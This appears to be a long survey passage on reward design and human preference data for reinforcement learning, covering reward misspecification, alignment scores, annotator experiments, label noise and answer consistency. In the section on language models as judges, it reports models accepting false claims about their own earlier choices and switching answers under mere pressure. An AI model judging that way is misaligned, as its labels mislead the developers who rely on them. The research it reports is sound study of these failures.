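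The finished rewards can, however, be compared with preferences that almost everyone shares. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions and calculated the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the car that crashes gets the higher total.

A second test asks how much risk a reward function would accept. It finds the probability of success, p, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

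G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example in which a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. This reward function correctly ranks staying parked above a crash, but p, the probability of success at which driving and staying parked score equally, is only 0.83. Driving would therefore score higher on average even if one trip in seven ended in a crash.

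Knox and colleagues calculated how far a car would have to drive per collision to be acceptable under each of the nine published reward functions. Even the strictest function allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A designer might object that a large collision penalty teaches a beginner agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. This preserves a record of what the designer actually wants, which is lost if the only penalty is one that suited an early stage of training.

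*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 practitioners a simulated task in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The practitioners had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function so that the agent would be free of hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible.

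The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53 per cent of the practitioners wrote functions whose best policy was not the intended one. Most had scored how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose someone gives −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.8 for only hungry, 0.9 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. Those scores are reasonable. But if the food is three steps from the water, an agent that eats whenever it can averages about 0.51 a step, because it spends more than a quarter of its time thirsty. An agent that never eats, and instead stands at the water and keeps drinking, averages about 0.64.

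Of the practitioners, 68 per cent also overfitted their reward functions to the algorithm and settings they used to design them. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats some alternative under that algorithm and those settings but loses to the same alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In separate computer experiments, they compared thousands of reward functions for the same task under different algorithms, learning rates and discount rates. The ranking of the functions under one set-up was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another.

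This experiment does separate errors from changes of mind. The practitioners knew the goal and it never changed, so a reward function that taught the agent to do something else was an error. They might have revised their reward functions because they learned more about the algorithm, but not because they learned more about what they wanted. Because the goal was known from the start, the experiment can't show how well people discover a goal they don't yet have.

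These studies describe a period when people wrote and revised most rewards themselves. Language models now do much of that work, in loops like those in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but someone still has to decide whether the resulting objective is the right one.

### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

Instead of training an agent after every change, a designer can ask whether a reward function ranks examples of behaviour as a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* presents a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour. The person compares pairs of runs, or of policies that produce a known mixture of runs, and the software checks each answer against the totals that the reward function gives. The score is

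(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's preferences. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that every preference is reversed.

If the driving example also included a car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, its average reward would be 4, so the reward function would rank it above the parked car. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Someone still has to check which pair is wrong, because all pairs count equally and the score would be the same if the disagreement were trivial.

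The score can be computed without knowing the true reward, and potential shaping doesn't affect it when the runs have the same starting conditions. But it assumes that the person's preferences are not circular. For the warehouse manager who preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of weights could score above 0.33, because any set contradicts at least one of the three answers. A designer who saw only the score might keep adjusting the weights when the problem was in the answers.

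Eleven practitioners tried the score on the task with food and water. They chose between two reward functions to satisfy a supposed expert, who had ranked 12 runs, and made four such choices in each of three conditions. The researchers counted a choice as successful if the chosen function produced better agents than the other one. They averaged the results over several algorithms and settings to avoid rewarding a function for being overfitted.

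| What practitioners saw besides the expert's ranking | Successful choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their alignment scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, their scores and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When participants saw only the reward functions, more than half did no better than chance. But the score was an unusually good guide here, because the expert's ranking came from the same measure the researchers used to judge the agents. A human expert who sometimes erred would give a less useful score. Since the ranking was fixed, a better choice showed that the participant understood the reward functions better, and nobody's view of good behaviour could change.

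In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic. Eleven practitioners set eight weights from scratch for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. This time the expert was one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see 15 of these pairs and the total that their current weights gave each clip, but only six saw the alignment score.

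Agents trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad 63 per cent of the time in the group that saw the score, and 20 per cent of the time in the group that did not. The difference is large but comes from very few people. The group without the score had five people, and its average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one person succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more person succeeding as often would have doubled the group's average. The score also reduced the reported workload by 30 per cent, but tuning remained slow, with participants changing the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

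Participants were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so the difference is evidence about the effect of the feedback they received. The expert could not revise the 148 answers after seeing what the agents did, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person's preferences improve during reward design. A practitioner who tunes the weights until the score stops rising is also fitting them to the expert's mistakes.

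Muslimani and colleagues then removed the manual tuning by training reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. This differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss in how strongly a surprising answer changes the model. Suppose the model currently scores option A 3 points above option B, and the respondent picks B. With the usual loss, the answer acts on that gap at 0.95 of the maximum strength. With the smooth score at its basic setting, it acts at only 0.01 of the maximum. One careless click on an easy question therefore does little damage, but the model will also adjust slowly when a respondent has learned something surprising and changed their mind.

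The researchers prove that mislabelled answers don't change the best reward function if each pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. The proof holds in the limit where the smooth score becomes the exact one, and it assumes that some available reward function fits all the correct answers. This protects against occasional slips, even when some pairs are harder than others. It would not help the manager whom a leading question pushes towards A seven times in ten, because the wrong answer is more likely for that pair.

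### Rewards built before training

If watching trained agents causes overfitting, a designer could ask all the questions before training any agent. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method called EARS that does this. In the first stage, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features and a likely range for each. For setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

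In the second stage, the software generates outcomes by picking random values from those ranges. It shows pairs that differ on at most two features, choosing the pairs about which the reward function is most uncertain. It then uses the answers to fit a weight for each feature. No agent ever acts in the environment, so the reward can't become overfitted to a learning algorithm in the way Booth and colleagues observed, and early answers can't affect later questions by changing how an agent behaves. Early answers can still affect which pairs the software asks about.

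No people answered the questions in the experiments. In one test, the researchers gave a language model a description of an objective and had it label the pairs. They compared the result with a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. A separate language model wrote two kinds of description. It wrote the realistic kind, meant to resemble what a careful person might write, from a summary of the true reward function, and the detailed kind while seeing the function's code. The table gives the alignment between each result and the true reward function, averaged over three runs.

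| Task and true objective | Realistic: direct | Realistic: EARS | Detailed: direct | Detailed: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: balance strictness and infections | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: balance speed and safe distances | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
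| Traffic: speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much better than direct prompting when the aim was to keep a diabetes patient's health risks low. Both methods did worst on the two objectives that explicitly balance competing goals, where people most need elicitation. With the realistic description, the pandemic reward from EARS agreed with the true reward on fewer than a third of pairs. The language model answered consistently enough to produce a reward function, but the description evidently didn't specify how to balance the competing goals.

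Tests with answers simulated from the true reward function used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need almost three hours to give 1,000. The version for error-free answers looks for weights that satisfy every answer, so it may find none if a single answer contradicts the others.

Asking before training also prevents respondents from learning what is feasible. A health official might say they would accept a year of strict rules in exchange for almost no critical cases, when no policy could achieve that. The answer is still useful if the official trades strictness against critical cases at the same rate for possible and impossible outcomes, which fitting fixed weights assumes. But an official who later sees the real options may want something different. EARS asks nothing after training, so a reader couldn't tell from its record whether that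 official had learned something or had never held the first preference firmly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether people can reason meaningfully about impossible outcomes, and propose a study with domain experts to find out.

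## Experiments with annotators who compare AI behaviour

An annotator whose labels train a reward model usually sees two outputs and picks one, often without learning what the trained system does. Developers decide how to phrase the question, what to show beside the outputs and how much to tell the annotator about what the answers are for. Experiments on annotators have varied each of these choices.

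### Ratings against rankings

A developer can have annotators score each answer on its own or choose between two answers. If both methods measured the same preference, the answer with the higher rating would usually win the direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs and could call them equal. For each format, the researchers combined three people's judgements into one label. They then converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 were equal.

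The formats disagreed on 59 per cent of the pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that fell into each combination.

| | Compared as equal | Answer 1 preferred | Answer 2 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14 per cent of the pairs. In another 45 per cent, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Many of the ties mean little, because about 80 per cent of the answers scored above 4, which left three grades to separate most of them. An annotator who gives two answers a 6 may still think one is better. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with half the time for coin flips.

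It is less clear that the format caused the disagreement, since different people used each one. Bansal and colleagues also checked a fourth annotator against the majority of the other three within the comparison format. They agreed 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second is based on labels that each combine three people's judgements, which should be steadier than one person's and so should agree more often. Still, much of the 59 per cent may be ordinary disagreement between people.

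In a third format, annotators saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 per cent of pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two answers side by side. In one of their examples, people comparing answers preferred a dense one to a dull one, while raters penalised the dense one for being hard to read and for not following the instructions. This may well happen often, but the study did not include a second round of separate ratings, which might have disagreed with the first just as much.

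The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 42,000 pairs in both formats, which avoids the problem of different annotators. Its preference reversed between formats on 9 per cent of all pairs, or 38 per cent of those where it picked a winner in both. The model is old and its errors may not resemble a person's, but the two formats gave different results even with the same judge.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When people judged by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A developer would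 therefore find training on comparisons clearly better when evaluating with comparisons, but almost no different from training on ratings when evaluating with ratings.

Like Ou and colleagues' comparison of six interfaces, this study can't show how often one person's rating contradicts that same person's choice.

### Training annotators to fit the choice model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people answer as a choice model assumes, rather than looking, as researchers usually do, for a model that describes how people answer. They taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared short clips of the vehicle. Because the researchers had taught the reward function, they knew what each choice model predicted and could check whether software recovered the reward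 function from the answers alone.

In three experiments, researchers tried to move people towards judging clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, or by regret, the shortfall from optimal decisions. In the first, they displayed one of these numbers beside each clip without telling participants to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the numbers, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs of clips. In the third, the researchers changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

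| Intervention | Target | People (treated / control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Did software learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, a worse one |
| Train, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
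| Train, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Here, one reward is "better" than another if it more often led to near-optimal behaviour, meaning a score at least 90 per cent of the way from a random policy's score to the best possible score.

In the new game, participants steered a spaceship under a different reward function. Those who had learned to add up rewards continued to do so, but the answers of those who had learned to calculate regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained people's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Calculating regret means working out the best possible play from each position, and this group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. There was also less room for improvement, because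 untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. The researchers suggest teaching regret as a quick intuition instead of a calculation.

A close fit to the choice model didn't guarantee a good reward. In the original game, training people on partial return made their answers match the model much better, yet the software learned a worse reward from them. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of identifying a reward function under that model. In the spaceship game, training people on regret left the fit unchanged but improved the learned reward. With ten people per group, chance may explain some of this. The significance tests also compared individual answers, although 50 answers from the same person aren't independent.

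Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the regret model, in which preferences depend on the quality of the decision and not on luck.

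What the developer knows determines whether such interventions correct a measurement or manufacture the desired answer. In the delivery game they mostly look like corrections, since everyone had learned the same reward function and the interventions brought the software closer to recovering it. With the earlier warehouse clips, respondents should favour the litter clip if asked about immediate outcomes and the other clip if asked about decision-making. The software can learn from either answer if it has a record of which question the respondent was answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting both kinds of answer. For example, people judging by partial return would reveal that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and people judging by regret would reveal that buying the ticket was a poor decision.

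In a real project nobody knows the reward function, so software could only show annotators a number based on its current guess. People in the first experiment followed the displayed number although nobody had told them to. If annotators did the same with a guess, their answers would appear to confirm it, and the developer would become more confident without having learned anything. Teaching a method of judging is less risky because the annotator still makes the judgment. But the method can still leave out something the annotator cares about, such as whether a robot parks where it will block a fire exit an hour later. A developer could check for this by showing annotators the trained system and asking them to judge it in their own terms. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored the trained agents by the reward function they had taught, which was the right test for their purpose but can't reveal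 such an omission.

### Swapped answers

Annotators may also lose track of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a procedure from choice blindness research, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the item a person chose for another and asks them to explain the choice. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

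Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, participants saw one answer on a new page, under a heading that labelled it as their choice, and were asked to explain why they chose it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The page didn't identify the answer by letter or show the other one. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 people missed all four.

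Some of the explanations are striking. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But this kind of explanation was in the minority:

| What the explanation drew on | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said it was the wrong answer | 18 |
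| Content of the answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| Content of the substituted answer | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

When a swap went undetected and the participant's explanation matched one of the answers, it matched the original choice 62 per cent of the time. These participants evidently remembered something about their original preference, even though they did not object. Two-fifths of all participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, and nine of them had never objected to one. Paid workers who notice a swap may well assume that the website has made an error and carry on.

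Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether an annotator silently notices a swap, because the label is corrupted either way. But the swap came after the participant had chosen, so an ordinary labelling platform would have stored the original, uncorrupted choice.

An annotator who misses a swap may still have a preference. A person might prefer one answer for good reasons, forget its wording within seconds because the text was unfamiliar, and still choose it again the next day. To test this, researchers would have to show annotators the same pair twice, which Wu lists as future work. The experiment is better evidence about written explanations, which some developers collect to check quality. A fluent explanation can describe the answer that the annotator rejected, so it doesn't prove that the label reflected a considered preference.

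The result matters more for interactive searches, where software often reminds respondents of their earlier answers. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a switched photograph tended to favour that face in later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. A search that misreported an earlier answer might therefore lead the respondent to adopt the misreported preference.

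### Language models as judges

Developers sometimes replace annotators with language models, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen of them. After each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, the experimenter calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time.

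The models easily detected the error when their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a letter at first, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every error.

Direct pressure changed the models' choices far more often than a false claim did. Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, said the other was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time without being given an argument. A judge that yields this easily mainly reports the prompt writer's opinion. The fifteen models tested included small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so these rates may not hold for current models.

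### Wrong labels and the learned reward

Wu tested how much unreliable labels harm reward models by training them on about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, with some of the labels randomly flipped. The main measure was the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. Flipping 16 per cent of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and flipping 33 per cent halved it for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score, hardly changed until a large share of the labels was flipped.

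The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between their scores. If 30 per cent of the labels flip at random, A wins only 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and the gap falls to 0.49, but A still gets the higher score. The table compares this calculation with Wu's results for the smaller model.

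| Labels flipped | Expected gap for an 80–20 pair | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.49 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 | 44% |

In the invented example, a flip rate of 22 per cent would halve the gap without changing the winner, so a halved gap is weak evidence that the reward model has become worse at choosing. The last column is more worrying, because at 30 per cent corruption the model reversed one pair in five while its accuracy fell by less than five points.

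Wu also had the corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers, and used the uncorrupted model to score their picks. With half the labels flipped, choosing among more answers did not improve the picks, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising. Accuracy had fallen to chance in this case, so any accuracy check would have revealed the damage, although Wu describes such damage as invisible to standard accuracy checks. That description fits 10 per cent corruption better, since accuracy there fell by less than a point.

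Flipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu thinks real mistakes also cluster in close cases, though the human experiment did not test this. Wu's evidence is that the language-model judges accepted false claims more often when their original choice had gone against the human label.

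All these errors were random or chosen by rule, and Wu measured accuracy against uncorrupted test labels. Developers normally collect their test labels from the same annotators and through the same interface as their training labels. If the interface leads most people to favour longer answers, both sets will contain that bias, and a reward model that learns the bias will look accurate. Even a large error can go unnoticed. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI ratings, that someone found by reading the data months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

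### Answering in order to train an AI

Annotators who know that a system will learn from their answers may answer differently. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other, the responder, either accepts or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Participants played 24 rounds as the responder and received offers of $1 to $6 from partners described as people or AI. They had a small financial reason to accept, since the researchers paid them 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

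In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. They refused more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3, than 103 people who had heard nothing about training. They may have done so for their own gain, because a fairer AI would offer them more in the later session. The second experiment therefore included 107 people who were told that their answers would train an AI that only others would face. They too refused more unfair offers than a control group, and did not differ significantly from the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves.

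Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will pay to make AI fair, but acknowledge other explanations. Participants might have hoped that strangers would return the favour, and refusing a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university summary of the team's later work, Kool cautioned that the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

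The new behaviour could also continue after the training ended. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report that people who had trained an AI continued to refuse unfair offers more often in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. A developer therefore could not learn how these people would normally behave just by telling them that the training was over.

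Knowing about the training may not be enough to change people's answers. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices but chose not to read how it would do so. These participants behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details refused unfair offers more often. The details may have changed their behaviour, or people who care about fairness may be more likely to read them.

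The extra refusals are a distortion for some purposes. A company that wants to predict how often customers will turn down a $2 offer needs to know what people do when nobody mentions training. But a person who refuses $2 in order to teach an AI is expressing a view about what an AI ought to offer, and a designer choosing an objective usually needs to know that view.

The answers can change what the AI does. Suppose an AI proposer learns to keep as much money as it can. If 80 per cent of people accept $2, offering $2 earns it an average of $6.40, which beats the $5 it would keep from an even split that everyone accepts. If people thinking about training accept $2 only half the time, the offer earns an average of $4 and the AI switches to the even split. Participants who wanted a fair proposer would get one, but it would overestimate how often other people refuse $2.

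This works only if people guess correctly how the system learns. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants what the AI would do with their choices. An AI that copied the responders would learn to refuse unfair offers, rather than to make fair ones. People can also overcorrect. If the warehouse manager's true weight on speed is 0.50, but the manager expects other annotators to favour speed and so answers as though it were 0.40, software that takes the answers literally will choose policy C instead of B. Telling annotators how the system will use their answers would reduce the guesswork but also make deliberate exaggeration easier.

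It would help to ask "What would you accept?" and "What should the system offer?" separately, and to store the answers separately. Otherwise, a developer who combines labels from informed annotators with the ordinary behaviour of users who never read the notice will average what some people want from the system with what others will put up with.

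## Repeated judgements by the same people

To find out how often people contradict themselves, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. The share of questions that get the same answer both times is the person's test–retest consistency.

RLHF datasets rarely allow this calculation, because annotators seldom score the same output twice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two public datasets that contain some repetition. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales that run up to 100.

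### Similar prompts in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. To measure similarity, they used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM (identical texts have a similarity of 1), but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores.

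| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between the two scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

Neither percentage is a test–retest rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the annotator may have been right to score the two responses differently.

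A bigger problem with the PluriHarms figure is that it includes differences the researchers expected. Its 673 pairs of scores come from 100 people and seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged only three of those seven to be equivalent. In the other four, which supplied 392 of the observations, they expected one prompt to score as more harmful. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asks for days of systematic abuse with the injuries described. An annotator could sensibly score the second prompt 20 points higher, but doing so would still add to the 35.7 per cent.

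On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. These are better estimates of inconsistency, but they rest on only three pairs of prompts, and even the equivalence of those pairs is debatable. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but someone who knows little about reactors could mistake the second for an engineering question. That would be a factual error, and would show little about how firmly the person objects to sabotage.

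Some of the PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7. Yet the inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differed by 35 points.

### Four kinds of answer

Those closely examined pairs were 44 cases in which an annotator scored an identical prompt and response from the same model at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four kinds. The first, the non-attitude, is an answer from someone who has no preference. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that some people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random.

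| Kind of answer | What the annotator is doing | Example from PRISM | Cases | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering only because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgement from whatever stands out at the time | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
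| Measurement artefact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading | A response that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Expressing a real view that is still forming | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

Each kind calls for different treatment. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. If the annotator has no preference, the same statistical model will still produce a score, but it will be meaningless.

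It is much harder to tell which kind of answer a particular case is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because their scores had changed, so they can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. The coders also relied on judgement, considering the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such material. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence for their taxonomy, but it largely results from the coders' use of content type to classify the cases.

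Many of the same scores could have other causes, and two scores aren't enough to tell which one applies. An annotator who scored an accurate explanation of geocaching at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another may have had no preference, or may have moved the slider the wrong way. An annotator might also give "You're welcome!" a low score out of annoyance with the advice that came before it.

The 44 cases are also weak evidence about moral judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues' main concern, because only four involved contested values. Greetings probably dominate the sample because people type "Hello" more often than they repeat a political question word for word.

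Even perfect consistency would not show that an annotator had answered the intended question. One person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, and each may apply their own meaning reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating questions can't detect this. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same item.

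### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would get. They split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

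Removing annotators at random would flip some labels too. If six of ten annotators call a prompt harmful, removing five of the ten at random flips the majority 26 per cent of the time. So the 18.6 per cent is evidence about inconsistency only to the extent that it exceeds the rate random removal would produce from the same data.

The difference in average ratings is harder to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect the scale. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, and someone who always gives 100 will pass every consistency check without reading a prompt. Filtering could therefore select severe annotators instead of thoughtful ones. If the two halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. The shift of over 13 points that the paper's abstract attributes to filtering is the gap between the halves.

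A developer can't easily predict who will be inconsistent, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve the reward model. Doing so might make the model worse if the people who change their answers are the ones who notice that a case is difficult.

### Kidney allocation over several sessions

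The PRISM analysis had to rely on repeated questions found after the fact. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) planned the repetition in advance, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) had used a similar design for the same kind of decision, but with fewer than 50 participants.

Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen so that people would not recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over a period of up to two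 weeks, so each person judged each repeated case six to ten times. They were probably more conscientious than most annotators, since 1,227 people passed the attention checks and only these 404 finished at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. A person who tossed a coin each time would depart from their most common answer about 34 per cent of the time over six repeats and 38 per cent over ten, so even on the hardest cases most people weren't answering at random. But someone who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions 32 per cent of the time.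 A developer who asks only once can't tell whether they got the person's usual answer.

Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when a case was difficult for them, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to decide. They conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, however, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts more changes in close cases even for a person with fixed values.

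The link with the number of features matters more for filtering. A person who gives a kidney to whoever has waited longest will rarely change an answer, while someone who also weighs children, life expectancy and the chance of rejection will face more close calls. Removing the second person's answers would make the data more consistent, but it would favour a simpler moral view only because people can apply it more reliably.

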